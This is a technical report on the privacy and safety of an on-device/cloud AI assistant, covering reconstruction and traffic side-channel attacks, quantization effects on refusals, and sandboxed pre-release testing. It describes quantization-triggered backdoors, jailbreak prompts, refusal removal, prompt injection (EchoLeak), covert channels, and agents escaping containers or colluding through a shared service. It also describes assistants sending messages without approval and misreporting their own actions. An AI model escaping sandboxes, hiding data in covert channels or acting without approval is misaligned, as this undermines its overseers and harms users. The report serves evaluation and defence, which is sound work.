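Fan and Wang tested the ActInv attack on 805 general questions and 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors. On six Qwen3 models, it recovered more than 98% of the tokens on average in both sets. It was least effective on the smallest of four Falcon models, but still recovered about 92% of the tokens, enough that a reader could follow almost everything a patient wrote.

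Nikolaou and colleagues, whom the paper cites, proved that different prompts almost always produce different intermediate numbers. This helps explain the success, because the numbers still contain the information needed to identify the prompt. ActInv recovers all the tokens at once, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues' attack recovers them one after another, so ActInv's computation grows with the square of the prompt's length instead of the cube.

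Li and colleagues keep some adapted weights on the device because keeping part of the model secret should make the attack harder. However, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who do not need the exact weights. They can train a separate model to translate the numbers back into text, or align the numbers with those of a similar public model. In Ana's case, the provider trained both models, so it would know the device's layers unless the phone changed them after installation.

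The effect of the split's position is less clear. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reconstruction became much harder at deeper layers. Huang and colleagues agree that the attack is trivial after a very early split and difficult after a very late one, but they consider the middle the worst place for privacy because the numbers there carry so much context. Fan and Wang found that some layers resist reconstruction much better than others. The evidence does not support a general rule such as "split at layer twelve", so a provider has to test its own model at the layer where it splits the model.

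Adding random noise to the numbers is a common defence, but Huang and colleagues warn that noise strong enough to hide the words usually also makes the answer incoherent. ActInv also worked against ordinary random noise. Fan and Wang propose PriPert, which chooses the direction of the noise so that it disturbs the reconstruction more than the answer. They report considerably better protection with a small loss of quality. The provider could adapt its attack to PriPert, so people who did not design PriPert need to test it.

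### Reading the traffic from outside

An outsider on the network can watch encrypted traffic but can't see everything the provider sees. Cloud assistants usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but adds only a roughly constant amount to the size of each piece. The sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them form a pattern that depends on the answer.

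In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 cloud models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded only the size and timing of the encrypted replies. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on phrasings not in the training data.

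For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (81.9% to 84.0%) and Amazon's Nova models (71.2% to 77.5%), possibly because those services send tokens in larger groups.

A real observer would face far more background traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. In a million conversations, about 100 would be about money laundering, and the observer would identify 5 to 20 of them.

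The estimate of no false alarms is less certain than it looks. Even if a classifier raised none on all 11,716 background questions, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900 at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 background conversations for every target, that rate would produce between two and three false alarms per target conversation, and the observer would still miss most of the targets. A government that acted on these alarms would mostly pursue the wrong people. However, the attack improved with more training data, and a determined observer could collect much more than two researchers did.

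McDonald and Bar Or tried to counter the attack by padding each piece of the answer with random data, sending tokens in groups, and inserting fake packets. Each method weakened the attack, but none stopped it. The researchers told the providers about the problem before publication and worked with them on initial countermeasures. A provider could hide the pattern better by sending the whole answer at once and padding it to a standard length, but the user would see nothing until the answer was complete.

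TEEs do not prevent this attack, because it does not require access to the server. A relay hides Ana's address from the provider, but the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can still watch the traffic between her phone and the relay. Both WhatsApp audits rated the severity of the leak from the length of encrypted answers as low or lower. That rating may be fair for a summary that arrives in one piece, but it would be too low for an assistant that streams long answers about health or law.

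Split systems can add patterns of their own. To save bandwidth, Li and colleagues send only the part of the vocabulary that the user's language needs. With an ordinary computer as the edge device, this took about 49 kilobytes per token for English, 64 for Chinese and 154 for mixed text, so anyone watching the connection could probably tell which language setting the user had chosen. Their design also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Carlini and Nasr showed that the resulting changes in speed can reveal properties of a prompt.

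Routing by sensitivity can also reveal information, because an observer may be able to see whether the phone contacts the cloud. If Ana's phone usually contacts the cloud when she uses the assistant, a lack of contact suggests that she has asked about something private. Zhan and colleagues recognise that PRISM's routing could leak information, but argue that uncertainty in the classifier's output limits the leak. However, the device always takes the most probable route, so the observer sees a definite choice.

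### Leakage scores as lower bounds

If an attack recovers 40% of a private text, the system leaks at least that much to an attacker with the same data and knowledge. This score is a lower bound, because a better attack could recover more. If the attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Fan and Wang achieved near-complete reconstruction with a simpler method than earlier researchers used, which suggests that a reassuring score can become outdated even if the system doesn't change.

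The lower bound holds only if the score excludes what the attacker could have guessed anyway:

leakage = success with the data from the device − success without it

DecodeLeak needs this correction because many of the marked words can be predicted from the question. The correction hardly matters for ActInv, since nobody could guess 98% of a patient's message without any information about it.

Formal guarantees, by contrast, set an upper limit on leakage that holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented. But the limit covers only the data and steps in the proof. PRISM's limit applies to marked names, so it doesn't cover Ben's lost job if the request describes it in ordinary words. A provider can report both an attack score and a formal limit, as long as it makes clear that they may concern different parts of the request.

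These experiments also treat each request separately, but a provider may hold months of requests from the same user. If the phone randomly changes a flatmate's name anew for each request but the true name still appears most often, noise that hides the name in one request may not hide it across fifty. A test of Ana's assistant should therefore include long histories and give the attacker the uploaded data, the finished answers and the timing together.

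## Whether safety results from the cloud model hold for the edge version

The provider may have tested its cloud model on thousands of harmful requests and been satisfied with the refusals, but Ana's summaries come from a different model, the small one on her phone. Kaya points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies of the model that the developer evaluated. Developers usually check that the copy is still capable, but assume without testing that it still refuses harmful requests.

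### How the phone's model comes to differ

Several steps on the way to the phone can change how the assistant responds to a harmful request.

- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model has its own weights and learns the large one's refusals only as far as the training examples include them.
- Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. The software usually judges this by general language tasks, so Huang and colleagues warn that it can remove weights the model needs for refusing.
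- Quantization rounds the weights.
- Local fine-tuning trains the model further, for example on Ana's own messages. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) attributes the loss of safety mainly to new content. Models that trained on answers they had generated themselves became only slightly less safe.
- The server's large output filter may have only a small substitute on the phone, or none.
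- Updates reach phones at different times, so some phones keep a model that the provider has already corrected.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, call the resulting change "security drift". They stress that a compressed model may become safer as well as less safe. They also cite tests in which compression harmed models' tool use more than their general abilities, which matters for an assistant that can send messages.

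### Rounding a few weights

Most of the controlled comparisons concern quantization. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software maps each weight *w* to a whole number from 0 to 15:

stored number = round(w / S) + Z, limited to the range 0 to 15

S is the size of one step and Z is the stored number that stands for zero. To use the weight, the phone calculates S × (stored number − Z). If the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.7, S is 0.1 and Z is 8. Three weights might then change like this:

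| Original weight | Stored number | Weight the phone uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 11 | 0.3 |
| −0.26 | 5 | −0.3 |
| −0.06 | 7 | −0.1 |
| Sum: 0.02 | | Sum: −0.1 |

Imagine a very simple model that refuses a request if the weights that apply to it add up to more than zero. Suppose the original model refuses a request by a narrow margin, but rounding the weights to 4 bits brings the sum down to zero or below, so the 4-bit copy complies. With 8 bits, each weight can take 256 values about 0.006 apart. Rounding then moves each weight by at most 0.003, which is too little to change the result in this example, so the 8-bit copy still refuses. The 4-bit copy would also refuse a request that the original refused by a wide margin.

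Storing a model's weights in fewer bits introduces rounding errors. Many of these cancel out across the billions of weights in a real model, but they can still change whether it refuses a borderline request. The rounding shrinks a model with 3 billion weights from 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 1.7 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format, which takes 4.5 bits per weight because it also stores the rounding step sizes.

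### The same safety tests on both versions

Kaya compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether it would continue the reply. In another, each model wrote its entire reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals. The table gives the change from 16 to 4 bits in percentage points, according to an automatic judge.

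| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after a forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. Llama's fall reflects more refusals of jailbreak-style requests in general rather than better recognition of harm, since the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in that style.

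To find out why the models moved in opposite directions, Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Across six random versions of each model, the average change was close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated change, and enlarging them increased it. The effect therefore depends on the pattern of errors, which differs between compressed files. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the popular llama.cpp software, did not significantly shift either of the two models that the other 4-bit version had changed. A reviewer needs to know which compressed file the provider tested, not only that it was a 4-bit version.

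Other studies have made similar comparisons on a wider range of models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 unsafe requests and 300 invitations to deceive. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested three 4-bit quantization methods on two models, using 1,067 harder questions filtered from an existing safety test. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks succeeded on older models.

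| Study | Model | Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight small models | Harmful answers | 28.0% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Compliance with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% or 19.0%, by method |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Deceptive answers | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% or 53.7%, by method |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers | 93.1% | Not tested | 84.4% to 93.3%, by method |
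| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Safe answers | 84.8% | Not tested | 76.4% to 83.1%, by method |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Successful attacks | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Safety usually fell at 4 bits, but by very different amounts, and the choice of method could matter as much as the number of bits. The 4-bit method that kept Llama 3.1 safest was the least safe of the three for Mistral. Some of the differences are also small enough that they could be chance, such as the rise in Qwen3-4B's compliance from 14.7% to 19.0%, which is 13 requests out of 300.

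The studies disagree about how compressing a model to 8 bits affects its safety. Kaya found no significant shift, and Abbas and colleagues found slightly fewer harmful answers, while Chen and colleagues found a clear loss of safety. Chen and colleagues' attack used unusual settings for how the model picks its words, and these raised the attack's success rate from 0.3% to 29.8% before any compression. Their result therefore applies more to models under attack than to ordinary use.

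Larger models may tolerate compression better. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization raised the attack success rate by 3.0 to 4.4 points for a model with 7 billion parameters but did not raise it for one with 13 billion. This fits *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), an early study of larger models by Hong and colleagues, which found moderate quantization mostly harmless. But a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost up to 8.6 points with one of the 4-bit methods.

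### Why a quality check is not enough

A quantized model can write as well as the original but refuse fewer harmful requests, so developers can't use quality tests in place of safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and refusals across 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, text quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, whose quality score had risen.

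*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a milder example from medicine. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least accuracy of five models on medical knowledge questions, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% when it was compressed to 4 bits. The choice of model affected refusals more than compression did, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%.

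Kadadekar and Kaya report opposite results in what looks like the same case. Both compressed Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. The model's refusal rate fell by 20.9 points in Kadadekar's test, while its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's. The tests used different prompts and different software to make the compressed files, so both results may be right, and a provider can't assume either one holds for its own GPTQ file.

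Scoring can also exaggerate the effect. In the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, a program that looked for typical refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals. After correction with human labels, harmful answers had risen by only 2.6 points, because some replies that the program didn't count as refusals were harmless or refused in unusual words. The 2.6-point figure assumes that the automatic tools make the same kinds of mistake at both precisions, which the human sample was too small to confirm.

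Garbled text causes a similar problem. In a smaller Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Agnihotri and colleagues found that compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but the share of incoherent replies also rose from 3% to 42%. A reply that repeats one phrase over and over is not a refusal, but it probably doesn't help anyone do harm. The human raters in Kharinaev and colleagues' study had a separate category for such errors, and a review of Ana's assistant should have one too.

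Individual answers can change even when the average stays about the same. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites similar results from Dutta and colleagues, who found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If a reviewer finds one request that the cloud model refuses and the phone's model answers, that is a fault to fix, but it is not evidence that the phone's model is less safe overall.

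### Models that misbehave only after compression

Rounding causes these changes by accident, but someone can also cause them on purpose. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after ordinary quantization. Their *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a file format common in software for running models locally. Pan and colleagues had described similar dormant behaviour in other neural networks in 2021.

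A safety test of the full-precision model would not reveal this behaviour, however many prompts it included. The provider of Ana's assistant trains its own models, so it would mainly be exposed through a base model or a ready-made compressed file from someone else. Some quantization methods also use examples to tune the compressed model, and these need checking too. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on the 4-bit Llama 2 succeeded 18.5% of the time when one such method used ten harmless examples, and 77.4% of the time when it used ten harmful ones.

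Egashira and colleagues (2024) also tested a defence that adds a little random noise to the weights before compression. It disrupted the attack, although too much noise damages the model. Noise can also change refusals. In one of Kaya's random versions of Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by 6.5 percentage points, so a provider that uses this defence has to retest the resulting model.

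Q-resafe, Chen and colleagues' repair method, uses the original model's behaviour as a guide and adjusts only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that it brings refusals back to about the original level. It addresses ordinary losses of safety, but may not remove behaviour that someone has hidden deliberately. Provenance checks can show who made a file, but not how the model behaves. The compressed file that goes to users therefore needs its own safety tests, though these could also miss hidden behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

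### When the owner holds the weights

The provider has much less control over a copy of its model on someone else's machine than over one on its own servers. Kaya notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly, without needing clever prompts.

In a study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human raters judged 90.6% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers safe, compared with 58.7% for a copy with its refusals removed. A 4-bit version with its safeguards intact scored 90.8%, so deliberate removal did far more damage than careful compression. The copy with its refusals removed still scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original, so a reviewer who used only that test would have missed the change.

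A device's owner can refuse updates by blocking them or keeping the device offline. If the provider discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice, it can fix the cloud version that day, but it can't recall copies that people have already made. Someone could offer an altered copy to others online.

The provider therefore needs to assess two cases. It can count the refusals and filters as protection for Ana, who uses the app unmodified. If an owner wants to cause harm, the provider should assume the owner has removed these protections and assess what the model could then help with. A small model that writes rude letters to landlords may be acceptable, but one that could substantially help with a serious crime should probably stay on the server.

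### Guard models small enough for a phone

A guard model reads requests or answers and flags harmful ones. On a phone, it could replace the server's filter when there is no connection. Wang and colleagues list guards ranging from a version of Prompt Guard with 22 million parameters, which screens only inputs, to the largest ShieldGemma, with 27 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the smallest would need about 12 megabytes.

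Abbas and colleagues compared two guards with human labels on 86 answers, 27 of them harmful. The memory figures are estimates at 4.5 bits per weight.

| Guard | Harmful answers found | False alarms | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 15 of 27 | 15 | 0.6 GB |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 22 of 27 | 6 | 3.9 GB |

The smaller guard missed almost half of the harmful answers, and half of its alarms were false. The larger one did much better but would take more than twice as much memory as a 3-billion-parameter assistant. The comparison may make the smaller guard look worse than it is, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which it and the phrase-matching program disagreed. The sample also had only 27 harmful answers, so a few different verdicts would change the rates noticeably.

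A guard also delays each answer and uses battery, and the provider has to measure both effects on the phones it supports. Compression can change the guard's decisions, so its accuracy on the phone may differ from its accuracy at full precision.

### What a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose a reviewer checks that the assistant never sends a note without Ana's approval, and it passes all 300 tests. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

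(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests with no unapproved notes, the upper bound on the rate of such notes is 1%. If people used the feature a million times a day, the result would be consistent with up to 10,000 unapproved notes a day. The reviewer needs 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Kaya ran 100 prompts twice on the same model with random word choice switched off, and the replies were identical. Repeating one prompt 300 times under those conditions counts as one test, and 300 rewordings of it count as far fewer than 300. The formula is also meant for failures that never appeared in testing. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of jailbreak prompts even at full precision, so a reviewer should compare refusal rates instead.

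The bound applies to only one configuration. An assistant that runs on three chip families, with two bit widths, four versions of the phone's operating system and two versions of the cloud model, has 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 configurations. At 300 tests each, the total is 14,400. For 95% confidence that all 48 bounds hold at once, the 3 in the formula becomes ln(48 / 0.05), or about 6.9. Keeping the bound at 1% would then take about 690 tests per configuration, or about 33,000 in total.

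Spreading a small number of tests across all the configurations can still miss a high failure rate in one of them. If each configuration passed all six of its tests, 288 in total, the average failure rate would be at most about 1%. But a single configuration could still fail up to 39% of the time, and people whose phones use that configuration would face that risk every day.

### Choosing which configurations to test

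A reviewer can start by leaving out differences that cannot affect the claim. If Ana's phone is offline, the version of the cloud model makes no difference, which leaves 24 configurations. If all four system versions also run the model with identical software, only the chip and the bit width still matter, which leaves six configurations.

Faults in the handover between phone and cloud can depend on all four factors. Many such faults need only two particular settings to meet, such as an old system version and a new cloud model. Twelve configurations are enough to include every possible pair:

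| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 4-bit, old cloud | 8-bit, old cloud | 4-bit, new cloud | 8-bit, new cloud |
| Chip B | 8-bit, new cloud | 4-bit, new cloud | 8-bit, old cloud | 4-bit, old cloud |
| Chip C | 4-bit, old cloud | 8-bit, new cloud | 4-bit, new cloud | 8-bit, old cloud |

Testing fewer than twelve configurations would leave out some pair of chip and system. The plan can still miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings are combined. The reviewer should therefore add the configurations that most people use and any that seem especially risky, such as the oldest system with the 4-bit model. The report should also give the share of users whose configuration nobody tested.

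A quick screen can help prioritize full safety tests. Kadadekar's screen measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed since compression, because models that refused less also tended to lose their standard opening phrases. It put 23 of 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group and flagged all ten dangerous ones for direct testing. With only ten cases, though, the screen's true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar set the threshold using the same 45 versions and warns that other software would need a new threshold.

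### When a result may be carried over

Safety results are easiest to transfer between two phones with an identical model file. If the software and settings also match, and a sample of prompts produces the same text on both, the reviewer can reasonably apply one phone's results to the other. The reviewer should run the sample the way the phone runs it. Abbas and colleagues found that, with one 8-bit method, changing only which questions the server processed together changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the answers. A phone usually handles one request at a time, so a server test of the same file may not match the phone's results exactly.

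If the files differ, the reviewer can give both versions the same prompts and test whether their rates are close enough. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test will often miss a real change. Kaya set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and counted two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference fell inside it. After a forced start, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed with the automatic judge's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. With human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which was too wide to establish equivalence.

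Even a clear pass applies only to the kind of test that produced it. The same 4-bit Llama differed from the original by 10.3 points on jailbreak prompts. The margin also weakens any limit on the failure rate that the reviewer carries over from the original. If the original fails at most 1% of the time and the margin allows the compressed version to be 5 points worse, the reviewer can claim only that the compressed version fails at most about 6% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for clumsy summaries, but not for messages sent without permission, which need direct tests on the phone.

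A distilled or locally fine-tuned model needs new safety tests, because training may have changed it far more than rounding its weights would. For any result that carries over, the reviewer should record the software versions and the hashes of both model files, so that the result lapses when an update replaces either model or the software.

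## Testing models in sandboxes before release

To find out whether Ana's assistant sends messages without permission, testers have to give it the chance to do so. They can do this safely in a sandbox, where the assistant's actions affect only copies. The chat is fictional, a stand-in replaces the cloud, and the outbox delivers nothing. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, gives two uses for a sandbox: it limits the damage an untrusted program can do, and it lets researchers watch what the program tries to do. Testers need to watch because the assistant's account may be wrong, for example if it reports that it has sent nothing when the outbox holds a note to the landlord.

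### Where the boundary lies

Programs open files, get memory and reach the network through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where they place the boundary, which can be in a kernel shared with the rest of the machine, in a programming language's runtime, or between separate kernels. Sandboxes that intercept system calls are a mixture, because they put a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, in front of the real one.

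| Type | Boundary | Cost | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules, such as Seatbelt on macOS | The shared kernel refuses actions that a written policy forbids | Almost no slowdown, but good policies take work to write | Rules that are too generous; flaws in the kernel |
| Containers, such as Docker | The shared kernel gives each group of programs its own view of files and network | Low; containers start quickly | Careless settings; flaws in the kernel, which affect every container |
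| Language runtimes, such as WebAssembly | The runtime offers the program only selected functions | Developers must write or convert programs for the runtime | Flaws in the runtime; a function that allows too much |
| Intercepted system calls, such as gVisor | A substitute kernel handles most requests itself | Slower for programs that use many files or connections; some software won't run | Flaws in the substitute; requests that still reach the real kernel |
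| MicroVMs, such as Firecracker | Each sandbox has its own small kernel on simulated hardware | Extra memory for each sandbox; the processor must support it | Flaws in the software that simulates the hardware |
| Full virtual machines | Each sandbox has a complete operating system on simulated hardware | The most memory and the slowest start | The same flaws, with many more simulated devices to attack |

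The table's order from weak to strong is approximate. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but thinks the comparison between microVMs and rules such as Seatbelt depends on which attacks one expects. A separate kernel doesn't guarantee containment. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that a standard virtual machine cannot contain a model with strong hacking skills, because it offers too much to attack. Testers can reduce that risk by removing every virtual machine feature the test doesn't need.

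Convenience also influences the choice of sandbox. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses gVisor for its website, operating-system rules for its coding tool on customers' computers, and a full virtual machine for its desktop agent. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used AI coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Respondents complained about setting up sandboxes and sharing files with them. The sample came largely from Prasakis's own network, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

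The sandbox types in the table mainly protect the host, the computer that runs them. Prasakis treats the network as a second boundary, which protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and the outside world from the agent. A full virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host, but not the data or the outside world.

### The confinement problem

Better isolation reduces leaks but cannot eliminate them. Butler Lampson explained why in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and doesn't want the program to pass that data to its owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could hide data in something it has to send, such as the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel, a part of the system that nobody intended for communication. For example, it could alternate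 between heavy computing and idling, and another program on the same machine could read the changes in speed as ones and zeros.

Lampson's remedy for covert channels was to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern that the customer specifies. The system might have to slow the program down or add disk activity that the program doesn't need, so confinement reduces performance.

Programs on one machine share the processor, its caches and its power supply, so no sandbox on shared hardware isolates them perfectly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let programs read data the operating system had correctly kept from them. The LeftoverLocals flaw in graphics chips had a similar effect.

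The speed of a covert channel limits what it can leak. At one bit per second, a 20-character password (160 bits) would leak in under three minutes, but a copy of the phone's 1.7-gigabyte model would take about 430 years. Testers should therefore keep passwords and keys out of a sandbox even if its network is closed, and run the riskiest tests on a dedicated machine.

### How Inspect separates the model from its tools

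The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its own sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. Some, for example, could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the resulting free plugins for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

Inspect keeps the model separate from the sandbox where its commands run. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect, which sits outside the sandbox, sends the command in and returns the output to the model. The sandbox therefore doesn't need the model's weights or a key to the service that runs the model. It also can't start anything by itself at the beginning of a test, because every command comes from outside. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released tools that apply the same separation to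 everyday coding agents.

AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use the output a sandbox returns to attack Inspect's own code, and is considering countermeasures.

Testers choose the degree of isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it may run code.
- Host: how strongly the sandbox protects the machine underneath.
- Network: which outside systems the model can contact, if any.

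A sandbox's tools, internet access and isolation from the host machine can be chosen independently. A test of Ana's assistant needs several tools, because testers can't learn whether the assistant would send something if it has no way to send it. The test needs no internet access. How isolated the sandbox must be from the host depends on how skilled the model is and what else runs on the machine.

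The toolkit supports three environments. Docker Compose runs small groups of containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger sets of containers and adds or removes them as needed. Proxmox provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests. A written protocol helps testers choose, but a senior responsible owner and the technical lead decide case by case. The institute's American counterpart and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, have adopted parts of the toolkit.

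A sandbox's settings matter as much as its type. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that capable models can get out of badly configured containers. For that experiment, the institute placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine, and other testers can do the same when they are unsure of their containers.

### One test, from set-up to reset

Suppose testers want to check two claims about Ana's assistant: it never sends a message without her approval, and it uploads only the messages that a question needs. A test could run like this:

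1. The testers write a synthetic chat of forty messages between invented flatmates. It has typos, jokes, photos of receipts and an argument about who paid the plumber. The repair question is hard enough that the router should choose the cloud.
2. They plant markers, which are unusual details that each appear in only one place. The message about Ben's lost job mentions a kite factory, and an unrelated chat mentions a blue canoe. If the canoe appears in an upload, the testers know where the text came from. A strange fact often works better than a random code, because a model that paraphrases may drop the code but keep the fact.
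3. They add a prompt injection, a message that tells the assistant to send the note at once. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let instructions in an email extract sensitive data without any action by the user.
4. They replace the cloud gateway with a mock service on a closed network. It records each upload and passes the request to a test copy of the cloud model. It can also answer slowly, return an error or vanish in the middle of a request, so the testers can see how the phone copes. A mock outbox reports that messages have gone out but delivers none.
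5. They block all other traffic, load a saved image of the phone and start the run. A script plays Ana and withholds approval.
6. Software outside the sandbox records tool calls, file access, routing decisions, uploads and blocked connections. The assistant has no access to these logs.
7. A program scores the logs and the contents of the mock services. People also read a sample of the runs, including apparent passes, because a paraphrase can leak a secret without using any of the marked words.
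8. The testers delete the sandbox and restore the saved image. This must also clear caches and the assistant's memory, or one run can influence the next. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes agents in OpenAI's test systems that communicated through a service they shared.

With invented numbers, 300 runs might produce these results:

| What the logs show | Runs | Score |
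|---|---|---|
| A draft, a request for approval and no stray marker | 259 | Pass |
| A good draft, but an upload with text the question did not need | 30 | Privacy failure |
| An attempt to send without approval | 4 | Safety failure |
| No draft, because the assistant crashed or gave up | 7 | No result |

Anyone who read only the drafts would miss the 30 privacy failures. If the app's own approval check stopped the four attempts to send, the model misbehaved but the product's safeguard worked, and the report should include both findings. If only the sandbox stopped them, the product failed, because Ana's phone won't have the sandbox. The seven crashes count as neither passes nor failures, because counting them as passes would give a perfect safety score to an assistant that always crashed.

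Even if an assistant passes all 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/n rule. The passes would be even weaker evidence if the scoring program was broken. The testers should therefore first run an assistant built to upload a marker and send a note. If the program fails to detect either action, they must fix it before trusting any results.

### Emulators and real phones

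None of Inspect's three environments is a phone, but testers can partly make up for this with an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. They can set its battery level and connection speed. They can also save its state and start hundreds of copies from it, which suits the test above because every run should begin from an identical phone.

An emulator imitates the phone's software much better than its hardware. It usually has no equivalent of the phone's AI chip, so the local model runs on a different processor and may write different text. A real phone heats up and slows down after several long summaries, and a router that waits only a few seconds for the local model might then switch to the cloud. The router might also switch if the phone closes the model to free memory for the camera. Either switch can send private text to the server, and neither is likely to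 happen in an emulator running on a workstation with plenty of memory and good cooling.

The emulator also lacks the keys that a manufacturer builds into a phone. If the app uses those keys to show that it is running on a genuine device, testers may have to turn off that check, and their results then won't cover it.

Tests on real hardware need phones with fresh accounts, no SIM card and a Wi-Fi network that connects only to the mock service. They also take longer. If each run takes five minutes, including cooling and reset, 300 runs take 25 hours on one phone. At 300 runs each, the six combinations of chip and bit width from the earlier example would take 150 hours, or 15 hours with ten phones if the work divides evenly.

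A provider can test widely on emulators and check a sample on phones. It should run the same chats on both and compare the routing decisions as well as the answers. If the phones upload private text in nine of fifty chats and the emulators in three, the provider can't use the emulator results in place of phone tests.

### Whether the test resembles real use

A model may behave differently in a sandbox because it has different tools, because the data are artificial or because it recognises the test.

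If the released assistant can open web pages but the test version can't, the test provides no evidence about how the assistant responds to malicious instructions on a page. Results also depend on how much work the model is allowed to do. In AISI's sandbox tests, each doubling of the number of tokens a model could use, up to a limit of 2.5 million, raised the success rate by about the same amount. The result of a test that stops an agent after twenty steps may therefore depend more on that limit than on the agent's ability.

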